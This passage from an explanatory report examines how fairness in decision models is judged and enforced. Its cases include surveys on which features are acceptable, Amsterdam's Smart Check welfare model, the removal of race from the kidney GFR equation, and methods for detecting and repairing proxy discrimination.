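and call it the process fairness of a model that uses F. They then look for the set that makes the model as accurate as possible while 1 − approval(F), the share of people who object to at least one feature, stays below a limit t.

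They tested it on COMPAS records with nine features, including age, sex and race, after asking 200 Mechanical Turk workers about each feature. Nine features form 2⁹ = 512 sets, so they could train a model on every one. With the limit t set to 0, the search selected no features. Raising the limit added the number of prior offences, and accuracy rose steeply. Details of the charge and the juvenile record came next and improved accuracy little. At a limit of 0.55, the search dropped several of these widely accepted features and used only prior offences and age, and accuracy jumped again. Age predicts reoffending well, but many respondents thought it unfair to use. Beyond that limit, adding features hardly helped.

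So the lender can't assume that it will improve an acceptable model by adding one contested feature at a time, because the best model under a looser limit may use a different and shorter list of features.

Trying every set of features soon becomes impossible as the number of features grows. A second dataset, on people stopped by New York police, had 30 features and so about 1.1 billion possible sets. A faster approximate search came very close to the best answer on a 16-feature version. Such a search works well partly because adding a feature reduces approval less when the set already contains unpopular ones, since some people who object to the new feature already disapprove of the set.

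On both datasets, models that used the feature sets with high approval also had similar error rates for white and non-white people. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues explain that the approved features happened to have little association with race, and warn that this may not hold elsewhere. Most people would probably approve of the lender using payment history, but doing so could still count against recent arrivals.

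The method also does not set t, so the lender has to decide whether a gain of three points of accuracy justifies accepting a model to which 30% of applicants object.

### Whether respondents know enough

Respondents may be wrong about what a feature does, which is a reason to distrust these surveys. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues partly agree, arguing that people understand privacy and choice well enough but are bad at predicting how a feature will affect decisions. They therefore also asked whether using the feature would be fair if it made the predictions more accurate, and whether it would be fair if it made one group more likely than another to receive a false high-risk label. Approval was higher under the first condition and much lower under the second. Developers can measure which condition applies and use the matching answers, so respondents don't have to guess.

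This is a good but incomplete reply, because somebody still has to supply the measurements, and people respond to the figures they see. A 2024 experiment by Estornell, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, shows how strongly they respond. Unlike the COMPAS surveys, it also separated the people who choose an algorithm from the people subject to it.

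The researchers recruited 114 "selectors" and 1,404 "workers" on Mechanical Turk and told them, falsely, that an algorithm would hire workers to label photographs of dogs by breed. Algorithm 1 supposedly used only a worker's score on a trial set of photographs. Algorithm 2 added eyesight and age, which people in a pilot survey had judged relevant but outside a person's control. Algorithm 3 also added the parents' occupation and income, which the pilot participants had judged irrelevant and outside a person's control. In one version of the experiment, the stated accuracies were 73.0%, 81.9% and 94.7%. The researchers had invented these accuracies and hired workers at random, and they explained the deception to everyone afterwards.

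Each selector compared two of the algorithms. Selectors strongly preferred the more accurate one and mostly judged it fairer too. They rated Algorithm 3, which used the parents' income, as fairer than either of the others.

Workers who got the job hardly cared which algorithm had picked them. Rejected workers who saw accuracy figures were more satisfied, and thought the decision better justified, when the algorithm used features beyond the trial score. Rejected workers who had not seen the figures gave survey answers that barely differed between algorithms, but their behaviour did differ. At the end, every worker received a one-dollar bonus and could share it with the selector who had supposedly chosen the algorithm. Among rejected workers who had not seen the figures, fewer shared anything when the algorithm used their parents' income and occupation.

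A made-up number was therefore enough to soften people's objection to a feature that seemed irrelevant to the job. If the lender tells applicants that postcodes make its model "10% more accurate", it may get their approval whether or not the figure comes from a sound test. Respondents need measurements from someone other than the team that wants the feature.

The stakes in the experiment were small, with a bonus of 50 cents for those hired, so it doesn't show how someone would feel about losing a mortgage. Relevance was important in both the experiment and the COMPAS survey on bail, but choice had a modest effect in the survey and almost none in the experiment.

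### Who disappears in the average

The same experiment contains the clearest evidence that average ratings can hide the views of the people with the most to lose. Workers who reported poor eyesight rated the process about one point lower on a five-point scale than everyone else, a bigger gap than the one between people who were hired and people who were not. If one worker in ten has poor eyesight and rates the process 3, while the other nine rate it 4, the average is 3.9, so the feature looks popular.

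Estornell and colleagues expected the same pattern for age and parents' income, but workers at a disadvantage on those features felt much the same as other workers. So it isn't safe to assume that every disadvantaged group objects.

Judgments of fairness also varied with political views. In the companion survey on COMPAS, very conservative respondents rated features as fairer than very liberal respondents did, and liberals withdrew their approval more readily when a feature increased disparities between groups. A survey's result can therefore depend on who answers it. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues say they don't claim that Mechanical Turk workers are the right people to ask.

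One remedy is to report results for each group and require approval(F) to reach some minimum in all of them. Even a small group then needs enough respondents, since a share of 50% among ten people has a margin of error of about 30 points either way. Somebody also has to think of each group in advance. The researchers found the workers with poor eyesight only because they had asked about eyesight, and breaking down the answers by race, sex and politics would not have revealed them.

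A group's objection also shouldn't always be enough to exclude a piece of information. People who have missed payments would presumably object to the use of payment history, but a lender could hardly assess risk without it. The reason for their objection is what separates it from that of the carer with a two-year gap in the records, and a rating from 1 to 7 doesn't include the reason.

### Letting people write their own tests

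Two studies of credit rating asked members of the public to do work that specialists usually do. Both used the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 borrowers by 20 features, and a simple model with about 76% accuracy.

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) spent nearly two hours with each of 30 people. The participants picked the features they considered crucial for assessing fairness, matched each one with a fairness metric and said how much unfairness they would tolerate. Picking a feature usually meant asking for a check that the model didn't disadvantage people because of it, so these were requirements on the model's outcomes rather than its inputs.

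The published analysis covers 26 of the 30 people. On average they chose six of the 20 features, and between them they chose all but one. The most common choices were gender and foreign-worker status, with 21 people each, followed by age with 20. But 15 also chose the telephone feature, which records whether an applicant has given a number, and one of them called its use "just nonsense".

Most participants used different metrics for different features. They most often chose counterfactual fairness, tested here by changing only the feature in question and comparing the results. For age, the participants who chose this metric would tolerate a violation of 6% on average. For foreign-worker status, those who chose a metric that compares error rates between groups set a limit of 3.2%.

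Luo and colleagues contrast these limits with a legal benchmark of 20% and a customary 10% among developers, and conclude that the public is stricter. The comparison is loose, partly because the legal benchmark comes from a ratio of rates rather than a difference between them. If 50% of one group and 40% of another get loans, the ratio is 0.8, which just satisfies the rule, but the rates differ by only 10 points. Participants also chose their limits without being asked to accept lower accuracy or fewer loans in return for stricter ones.

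Very tight limits are also hard to test with small samples. If a model treated two groups of 100 borrowers identically, giving each borrower a 50% chance of a good rating, the measured rates would still differ by more than three percentage points more than half the time. A tester who applied the 3.2% limit to a sample of that size would reject many fair models. Turning the participants' stated limit into a usable test would take far more data or a rule for handling chance differences.

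Nine of the 26 participants said the metrics took a lot of time and effort to understand, and ten changed their priorities during the session. The worry about uninformed respondents is therefore partly justified. People without training could do the task, but some changed their first answers after an hour of thinking, and a quick survey collects only first answers.

The tool offered only metrics for comparing outcomes, so the researchers left out the answers of four people who wanted the model to judge whether applicants could afford the loan, using features suited to that purpose. For the same reason, they left out three others' requests to remove certain features altogether. They would also have left out the lender's owner, who wanted people judged "on their finances, not their background".

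*Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) closed this gap with a new tool and 18 new participants. Each participant first said in ordinary language what fairness meant. They then turned this into a measurable criterion by choosing an existing metric, combining several or building a new one. A researcher wrote code on the spot for anything the tool couldn't express.

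The 18 people produced 47 criteria. Eighteen of these were about how the model uses its features, more than any other type. Ten of them excluded features from training, and the other eight set conditions on how much a feature could count. One participant's criterion was, in the researchers' notation,

ω(credit history) ≠ 0, ω(savings) ≠ 0, ω(gender) = 0, ω(age) = 0, and ω(credit history) > ω(f) for every other feature f,

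where ω is the weight that the model gives to a feature. This comes close to a formal version of the owner's sentence, with the duty to use finances written next to the ban on using background. A program can check it in an instant.

In a model this simple, giving gender a weight of zero is equivalent to leaving it out, so proxies for gender can still affect the prediction. Another participant's criterion guarded against this. It required that changing a person's recorded gender not alter the prediction, and that men and women be equally likely to get a good rating. The first requirement is automatically met when gender has no weight, so only the second can detect a proxy.

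Participants could come up with such rules without having suffered a bad decision themselves. Thirteen reasoned by imagining other people's situations, often starting from well-known historical biases, while five drew on disadvantages of their own. One said a lender had refused them because they were an immigrant. The 18 participants were recruited in person through a university and had an average age of 31, so their answers can show only that this kind of translation is possible, not which criteria the public wants. The process also required a researcher and about an hour and a half for each participant.

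### Amsterdam's Smart Check

None of these studies had to produce a working system. When Amsterdam's welfare department built Smart Check, a model to pick out benefit applications for investigation, it asked people with something at stake which information the model should be allowed to use. During an investigation, officials can request bank statements, summon applicants and visit them at home. By the city's own figures, more than half of the investigations of applications found nothing wrong.

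According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished magazine investigation, the city excluded gender, nationality and age from the model, along with likely proxies such as postcodes. The finished model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry for Smart Check, also lists income and housing situation, and states that an employee would review every application the model flagged.

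The list excluded age partly because of the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021 and answered questions at further meetings. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, a local research platform, the council considered it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a sign of possible fraud, and disproportionate to process so much personal data to catch a small number of irregularities. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without enough transparency or democratic control.

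The council estimated that about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so for every 1,000 applications the model would process the personal details of about 970 people who had committed no fraud. People who object to this would still object whichever features the model used.

The city removed the variables that the council had criticised and carried on. It tested the first model on recent applications, which human experts then checked again with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists who obtained the model and group-level results, gives these figures for it:

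| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| All applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants with nothing wrong who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but by the last it treated Dutch applicants worse, because its flags against them were more likely to be mistakes. The city had decided to equalise the second measure because it thought every group should bear the same burden of needless investigations. People with a non-Western nationality had the highest rate on that measure, almost twice that of people with a Western one. The model had no nationality field, so the difference must have come from permitted features and the past investigations used for training.

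The developers then retrained the model, giving less weight to past errors by people with non-Western nationalities and more to those by people with Western nationalities. The gap between the two groups nearly vanished. But full-time parents were already more likely than others to be flagged when they had done nothing wrong, and that difference grew.

In a pilot on live applications in mid-2023, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations without making them noticeably more likely to uncover a problem. Openresearch.amsterdam reports more mildly that the model seemed to do better than the old method and that the test for bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports had more detailed figures, although it relied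 on the city to calculate them. Because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, the city had no results from the same period to compare it with. In both accounts, the city could not show that the model was free of unwanted discrimination.

In November 2023, the responsible alderman, Groot Wassink, ended the project because the city could not be sure of meeting its condition on preventing discrimination. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who had been advising the team, had recommended ending it earlier that month. The city council agreed with the decision on 17 April 2024.

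### Who can say no

The Participation Council had real influence over which features the model used, but in March 2022 it had none over whether the city should build it. The council's main advice was to stop, and the city took another 20 months to do so, after trying the model on real applicants. Openresearch.amsterdam describes citizen participation as crucial to the project, which is fair only for the choice of features.

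Feature surveys tend to give respondents no direct way to object to the model itself. The COMPAS respondents learned at the outset that judges had already started using the program. Someone who thought no program should have a role in bail decisions could say so only by rejecting the features one at a time. Under the approval formula, a model with no features scores 100% by definition, because there are no features to object to.

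Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, citing too much emotion about the benefit system and a fear of another scandal. That fear was reasonable, because a few years earlier the Dutch tax authorities had used a risk-profiling algorithm to look for childcare-benefit fraud and falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents. The council's refusal still counts as an answer even if the developers could have predicted it, and hearing it in 2019, when the design work began, would have been much cheaper.

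A stronger reply is that declining to build a model leaves in place the existing process, which can also be unfair. When the city tested its caseworkers, it found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. Anyone asked to choose between a model and no model should see figures like these for both. Such figures don't resolve the council's objection about privacy, however, and the city could also have tried to improve the caseworkers' screening without a model.

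Asking people is also different from giving them authority. A majority of applicants can't make it lawful to use ethnic origin, and Estornell and colleagues point out that a popular practice may still be wrong. In Amsterdam, the data protection officer, a data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the Smart Check project, while the one body that spoke for welfare recipients could only advise. Smart Check was eventually stopped because officials had accepted a condition beforehand, there was a test that the model could fail, and an alderman had the power to act on the result.

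The council's complaint about discrimination matched that condition, so it eventually influenced the decision. The city had set no test for the council's other complaint, about proportionality. It could have set one, such as a maximum number of blameless applicants whose data it would process for each case of fraud it found. Similarly, the lender can decide before it surveys applicants what level of objection, and from whom, would make it drop a feature or abandon the model, or it can wait for the answers and then decide how seriously to take them.

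## Removing a barred attribute and its stand-ins

After people agree that a model must not use some piece of information, a developer still has to remove it. In 2021, American kidney specialists removed the patient's race from an equation they used. The equation had only four inputs, but a task force spent ten months on the question.

The equation estimates the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), a measure of how much fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Doctors rely on it to diagnose kidney disease, choose drug doses and decide when a patient can start waiting for a transplant. To measure GFR directly, they have to give the patient a marker substance and track how quickly the kidneys clear it. Laboratories therefore usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. Researchers fitted the 2009 version to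 data on 8,254 people, so it is a learned model, though a tiny one. For anyone whose creatinine is above κ (0.7 milligrams per decilitre for women, 0.9 for men), the formula is

GFR ≈ 141 × (creatinine / κ)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

A 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.5 gets a kidney function estimate of 50 if the laboratory records him as non-Black and 57 if it records him as Black.

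The last factor, race, was included because studies had found higher creatinine in Black Americans than in white Americans with the same measured GFR. Nobody fully understands why, so race stood in for unmeasured causes. Critics objected that race is a social category that lumps together people of very different ancestry, and that a higher estimate makes a Black patient's kidneys look healthier, which can delay specialist care and a transplant. Defenders replied that the term captured a real difference, and that without it Black patients would get the estimates meant for everyone else.

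### How the task force gathered evidence

The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology announced the task force in July 2020. Its interim report, *Reassessing the Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases* (Delgado, Baweja and colleagues, 2021), describes its method. The members included kidney specialists, experts in laboratory medicine and drug dosing, and patients. At the first meeting they told each other which way they were leaning. They then questioned outside experts in confidence, and members with the relevant expertise moderated each session so that no one person could steer the whole inquiry. In January 2021 they held three open forums, one for students and trainees, one for clinicians and scientists, and one for patients, families and the public.

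The task force recorded its conclusions in 30 numbered entries and marked each claim in them as evidence or value. For example, it marked the difference in creatinine at the same measured GFR as evidence, and the claim that an equation should not be more biased for one race than another as a value. The lender could usefully do the same, because this stops a preference from being mistaken for a finding. The labels aren't always right, though. The task force predicted that a newer blood test would get cheaper with wider use and marked this as a value, but it is a factual claim that could turn out to be false.

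The members listed 26 ways to estimate GFR and narrowed them to five. They compared the five on availability of the laboratory test, ease of implementation, diversity of the people whose data were used to develop the equation, accuracy against measured GFR, consequences for care and research, and how well each option served patients. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, a later review, adds that patients, trainees and community members testified orally on the interim report, so they could object to a draft before the final recommendation.

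### Deleting a term and refitting the equation

Some hospitals had already deleted the last factor on their own, so that every patient got the non-Black estimate. The man in the example then gets 50 whatever his race. The alternative was to refit the equation to the original data without race. This changes the other numbers too (141 becomes 142, for instance, and the factor for age becomes 0.9938), and he gets 53.

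Deleting the race term produces different errors from refitting the equation without it. Suppose the term correctly adds γ to Black patients' estimates. Deleting it leaves their estimates γ too low and everyone else's unchanged. If researchers instead refit the equation without the term, on data in which a share π of people are Black, the common baseline rises by roughly πγ. Black patients' estimates are then (1 − π)γ too low and everyone else's are πγ too high. The two groups' errors differ by γ under both repairs.

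The equation's developers found a similar result in real data. They tested each version on 4,050 people, 579 of them Black, whose GFR other studies had measured directly. The table gives the median error in GFR units (millilitres per minute, for a standard body size). Cystatin C is the newer blood test.

| Version | Black patients | Other patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
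| Creatinine, race deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| Creatinine, refitted | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| Both tests, with race | 2.5 too high | 0.6 too high | 1.9 |
| Both tests, race deleted | 3.4 too low | 0.6 too high | 4.0 |
| Both tests, refitted | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 |
| Cystatin C alone | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low | 0.8 |

When the developers varied the share of Black people in the fitting data from 0 to 100%, the error in each group changed but the gap didn't. So whoever chooses the people in the data also influences how large the error is for each group.

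The equations rank differently on another measure doctors often use, the share of estimates that fall within 30% of the measured value. With race in the creatinine equation, that share was 85.1% for Black patients and 89.5% for others. After refitting without race, it was 87.2% and 86.5%. The refit therefore made large errors about equally common in the two groups, but it more than doubled the gap between them in typical error.

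The task force recommended the refitted creatinine equation for immediate use in every American laboratory, along with much wider use of cystatin C. The creatinine equation it retired did better than the new one by the task force's own value statement about equal bias. The task force had recorded as evidence in its interim report that the existing equations showed no difference in bias between Black and non-Black people. The requirement on inputs (no race) conflicted with the requirement on results (equal errors), and the task force gave priority to the first.

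Adding a better input, the cystatin C blood test, would have eased the conflict. With both cystatin C and creatinine, the refitted equation has almost no typical error for Black patients, and the gap between the two groups is slightly smaller than with the old creatinine equation. Delgado and colleagues give Medicare's 2020 payment as $5.12 for a creatinine test and $18.52 for a cystatin C test, and put the number of creatinine tests at over 250 million a year. Adding cystatin C to all of them would cost about $4.6 billion a year at that price, which helps explain why the task force gave priority to people with or at risk of kidney disease. Later evidence on the combined equations is encouraging but limited. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a 2024 systematic review, found that they overestimated GFR by 1.8 on average in both groups, but the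 uncertainty range for Black participants ran from an overestimate of 6.1 to an underestimate of 2.6.

The change also affected many people's diagnoses. The developers project that the refitted creatinine equation will add about 600,000 Black adults to those with chronic kidney disease and remove about 3.1 million others. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, puts the second figure at 5.51 million and argues for keeping race, saying that the old formulas led to the same treatment advice for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR. This objection is serious if the goal is equal treatment at equal kidney function, but it carries less weight with someone who thinks laboratories should not sort patients by race at all. The validation data don't quite support it either, since the old creatinine equation overestimated Black patients'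 GFR by about three units more than other patients'.

### Correcting the waiting lists

Changing the equation did not restore the waiting time that Black patients had already lost. American patients who are not yet on dialysis begin to collect waiting time for a kidney only when their estimated GFR, a measure of kidney function, falls to about 20. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5, the old equation gave 17.8 if he was white and 20.6 if he was Black, so a Black man had to get sicker before his time began to count. The refitted equation gives 19.2 for both.

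The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the national list, has required race-neutral estimates since 27 July 2022. A second policy took effect on 5 January 2023. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* explains that hospitals had to check their lists for Black candidates whom the old equation had disadvantaged and backdate the waiting time of those who qualified to what a race-neutral estimate would have given them.

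HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* summarises a 2026 study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues of the policy's results. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received a correction. The median correction was 1.7 years, and the total was 51,061 years. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the first year. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention*, a statement from one of the hospitals behind the study, reports that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. The researchers compared rates before and after the change, so something else may account for part of the rise. They also note that some transplant centres apply the policy more consistently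 than others.

The policy could not help people who were referred so late that they never reached the list. To help those who did reach it, hospitals needed to know which candidates were Black, which meant using the barred attribute to undo its effects.

### Why deletion may not be enough

Refitting was fairly safe for the kidney equation because creatinine, age and sex are weak predictors of a person's race. It is riskier for a loan model with 200 inputs. If the lender deletes ethnic origin and retrains, training can reconstruct it from surnames, postcodes and the length of a payment history whenever that improves the fit.

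One response is to compare the model's decisions across groups. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues argue in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) that this misses some cases and that an auditor has to look inside the program. In a companion paper, *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), they describe four versions of a bank's lending rule. In the first, the bank uses race openly. In another, it lends only in postcodes where nearly everyone is white. In a third, it also uses postcodes but selects a mixture that has no association with race, and the researchers don't want to forbid that.

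In the remaining version, the bank hides its discrimination by equalizing offer rates. Suppose 100 applicants live in white areas and 100 in Black areas, and half of each group are keen to borrow. The bank makes offers to the 50 keen applicants in white areas and the 50 lukewarm ones in Black areas. Both groups get offers at a rate of 50%, but no keen applicant in a Black area gets one. Only someone reading the program would see that it sorts people by area first.

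Datta and colleagues therefore define proxy use in terms of a program's parts. They split the program p into a piece p₁, which computes an intermediate value U from a person's data, and the remainder p₂, which uses U to reach the decision. The program makes proxy use of a barred attribute Z if, for some split, U is closely associated with Z and affects the decision.

They measure the association with entropy, H, which is the average uncertainty about a quantity in bits:

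d(U, Z) = 1 − [H(U|Z) + H(Z|U)] / H(U, Z)

Here H(U|Z) is the uncertainty left about U when Z is known, and H(U, Z) is the uncertainty about the pair. The association is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. The influence of U is the probability that a random person's decision changes when their value of U is replaced with a second random person's and everything else stays the same. A program has (ε, δ)-proxy use if some piece of it has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ.

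### A worked example

Suppose the lender's model refuses applicants with heavy debts and approves the others if they have at least three years of payment history. The barred attribute is ethnicity, and half of 100 applicants belong to an ethnic minority.

| | Short history | Long history |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 40 | 10 |
| Majority | 10 | 40 |

The suspected stand-in is the question "is the history shorter than three years?" The joint uncertainty about its answer and the barred attribute is 1.72 bits. Knowing either one leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the other, so the association is 1 − (0.72 + 0.72)/1.72, or about 0.16.

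To calculate the influence, suppose 60 of the 100 applicants pass the debt test. Swapping in someone else's answer to the history question doesn't change the decision for the other 40, since the model refuses them anyway. For the 60, the new answer differs from their own half the time, because half of all applicants have a short history. The influence is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If the lender has set both thresholds at 0.1, the check reports this piece.

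The detection algorithm computes the two numbers from a dataset for every sub-expression of the program and returns those that reach both thresholds. Datta and colleagues prove that it finds every sub-expression that fits their definition. They call each one it returns a witness, because it identifies the part of the model responsible.

The researchers pass each witness to a "normative judgment oracle", a person or committee that decides whether that use is appropriate or a violation. At the lender, a loan officer might argue that three years of records are the least anyone needs to judge reliability. Someone who has recently moved to the country might answer that foreign records would work just as well. The program can't settle this, but it lets them debate a more precise question than the feature surveys did. Instead of approving or rejecting "payment history" as a whole, they can bar the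 three-year condition and still let the model count missed payments.

If the oracle rejects the piece, the repair algorithm replaces it, or a nearby part of the program, with a constant. It tries the candidate replacements and keeps the one that best preserves a chosen measure of usefulness, such as accuracy. Suppose 36 of the 60 applicants who pass the debt test have a long history and 24 have a short one. Treating every history as long enough changes 24 decisions, while treating every history as too short changes 36. If the measure is agreement with the original model, the algorithm treats every history as long enough, and the lender now approves all 60. The algorithm then repeats the search until the program contains no piece that the oracle has rejected.

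Hospitals did something similar when they deleted the race factor, which amounts to replacing it with the constant 1, though they did not look for the best constant. One of the 26 options on the task force's list similarly used a single blended factor, weighted by the share of Black patients. In both cases the rest of the model is unchanged and still tuned to work with the original factor. Refitting would adjust it but can also bring a stand-in back, so the lender would have to run the detection again.

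### What the experiments found

Datta and colleagues tried this on census records of about 48,000 adults, with a model that predicts whether someone has a high income. They barred marital status and left it out of the training data. The first decision tree relied on "relationship status", which contains much the same information in more detail. They removed that too and retrained, but the new tree contained another stand-in, a condition that picked out people of one sex aged 31 or under whose capital losses were below a certain amount. Its association and influence were both 0.1. Deleting sex, age and capital losses might have damaged the model, so they repaired only that condition, and most of the tree stayed the same.

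Three other datasets produced cases for the oracle:

| What the model was for | Barred attribute | Stand-in found | Researchers' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising contraceptives in Indonesia | Religion | Low level of education | Potentially concerning |
| Finding pupils who need help | Alcohol use | Little time spent studying | Appropriate |
| Advertising credit cards | Health | Number of children | Possibly inappropriate |
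| Advertising credit cards | Health | Income below $33,315 | Justifiable |

In another test, they trained one tree to predict pupils' alcohol use and hid it inside a second tree that predicted grades. The detection method found the hidden tree every time. After repair, agreement with the original model fell in proportion to the hidden tree's influence, so removing a minor stand-in lowered agreement only slightly.

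These experiments are good evidence that the algorithms work as designed on small, readable models. They are much weaker evidence about the oracle, because the researchers played that role themselves. Nobody asked teachers whether study time is a fair basis for a decision about a pupil, or gave two committees the same witnesses to see whether they would agree. The researchers expect a company's privacy compliance team to do the job, with experts in law, ethics and technology. That list leaves out the people affected, who might well have views on a rule that disadvantages families with more children.

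### Who sets the thresholds

Datta and colleagues say that choosing ε and δ is a value judgement about how to balance privacy and usefulness. They suggest starting with the pieces that score highest on both measures. This is sensible advice for an auditor with limited time, but the lender must still decide where to stop.

The numbers are also hard to interpret. In the worked example, guessing that every applicant with a short history belongs to the minority, and that everyone else doesn't, would be right 80% of the time. Short history scores only 0.16, though most people would call it a strong stand-in. With two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no stand-in, a score of 0.1 corresponds to guessing correctly about 75% of the time, and 0.5 to about 94%. A committee that picked ε = 0.5 because it sounded moderate would let nearly everything through. The lender should ask the committee how well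 a piece of the model may predict someone's origin before it counts as a stand-in, and then convert the answer to a value of ε.

Even that conversion fails for inputs with many values. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common postcodes, half of them home only to the minority and half only to the majority. A postcode then reveals a person's group with certainty, but it scores only 0.10, because knowing the group only halves the number of possible postcodes. Datta and colleagues intended this, because almost any attribute can be predicted from enough inputs, and a rule against everything that predicts the attribute would forbid most learned models. They want to detect when a program uses the revealing part of the postcode, which works if the program contains a recognisable step such as checking whether the postcode is on a particular list.

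### Features that are relevant as well

Many stand-ins are also good reasons for a decision. Creatinine levels are higher on average in Black Americans, but neither side of the kidney debate wants to stop measuring them. Income is associated with ethnic origin in many countries, but the lender's owner has asked for a model that judges people on their finances.

American discrimination law deals with this partly through business necessity, which can excuse a practice that disadvantages a protected group. Datta and colleagues leave such questions to the oracle. They wrote in 2017 that American law did not treat voluntary characteristics such as hairstyle as proxies for race, however strong the correlation. The law might be different in another country, or in the same country ten years later. The lender should record the reason for each ruling so that it can find the rulings it needs to revisit.

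A yes-or-no ruling can be too blunt for a piece that is partly relevant. If a short history predicts default slightly and ethnic origin strongly, the committee may want the model to use it less. The definition allows this, since the repair only has to bring influence or association below the threshold. But somebody also has to choose a number for how much influence a relevant stand-in should have, and the committee would need to know what the model loses at each level.

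### When the definition goes wrong

Under this definition, the verdict depends on how a program is written, so two programs that always give the same answers can get different verdicts. Datta and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for any definition with four properties it ought to have: open use of the barred attribute counts as proxy use; replacing the attribute with a perfect predictor of it also counts; adding an input that the model ignores does not change the verdict; and a model whose inputs are all independent of the attribute has no proxy use. No definition based only on what a program computes, and not on how it computes it, can satisfy all four.

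This check can produce false alarms. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, describe a model that awards a bonus to anyone who is male and has met their goals, or is female and has met their goals. If everyone in the data is recorded as one or the other, the model rewards everyone who met their goals. But Datta's influence test changes "male" to "no" without changing "female" to "yes", which creates a person who is recorded as neither and gets no bonus. If half the employees are men and half of each sex met their goals, the "male" input scores 1 for association and 0.125 for influence. The check would report this input, and a human would have to notice that it is harmless.

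Simpler tests can also fail in the opposite direction, by missing discrimination. In another of Cooper and Bousdira's examples, the law allows only women to take three months of parental leave. To check whether a woman on this leave lost a bonus because of her sex, a tester would normally change "female" to "male" and compare the results. But no man can have taken that leave, so the tester has no valid case to compare, even if the model refuses every woman. Cooper and Bousdira propose examining the reasons for a decision instead. They count a decision as fair if some minimal set of unprotected facts guarantees it. They consider only combinations of facts that can occur, and they set aside any reason that a more general one covers. The lender would therefore need someone who knows the field to list the impossible combinations. The approach handles strict rules like the one on leave, but most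 stand-ins are only statistically associated with the barred attribute.

The problem is harder when the influence comes from many weak signals. Suppose a model has 25 yes-or-no inputs, each of which matches a person's group 60% of the time, and that the inputs are otherwise unrelated. Each input has an association of about 0.015 with the group, far below any threshold the lender would choose. But a majority vote of all 25 identifies the group 85% of the time and has an association of 0.23.

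If the model adds the signals together, the search can find the sum, because it checks groups of terms as well as single ones. With 25 terms, it has about 34 million groups to check. If the signals are scattered over different branches of a tree, the search examines each one separately and flags none of them. Datta and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also say that writing a deep neural network in their notation would make the program prohibitively large, which rules out most image and language models. Developers of those models more often try to discourage reliance on the wrong evidence during training, for instance by penalising explanations that show such reliance.

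The lender can cover some of the gap by also comparing approval rates between groups. Scattered signals that influence decisions will tend to produce a difference in these rates, which an auditor can detect without access to the program. The comparison doesn't show where the difference comes from or whether there is a good reason for it. It also misses a bank that balances its figures with offers to people who don't want them. Running both tests is worthwhile because they fail in different circumstances. Neither gives much protection against a company determined to cheat, and Datta and colleagues assume an honest company that gives the auditor accurate data.

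### Testing needs the barred data

Both tests require knowing each person's group. Similarly, the kidney table could be made only because the studies behind it had recorded race. Most of those studies let participants state their own race, and the researchers then sorted everyone into Black and non-Black. The table therefore doesn't show how well any version works for Asian or Native American patients.

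If a company hasn't collected the attribute, Datta and colleagues suggest that an auditor could infer it from other data. They admit this looks odd, since the auditor would be making the same inference that the rule forbids the model to use, but they argue that the purpose is different.

An auditor who infers the barred attribute could miss even a perfect stand-in. Suppose the auditor guesses ethnic origin from surnames and is right 80% of the time, with two equal groups and errors in both directions. A part of the model that matched people's true origin perfectly would match the auditor's labels only 80% of the time, so it would score 0.16 instead of 1 and could fall below a threshold chosen for accurate labels. Asking a sample of applicants directly would give better labels, though the people who agree to answer may differ from those who don't.

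European Union law also limits what data a tester may collect. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health and several other sensitive matters unless an exception applies. The prohibition covers inferred information, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic also counts as sensitive. Sex, age and marital status are not on the list, so tests for those fall under the ordinary rules on personal data.

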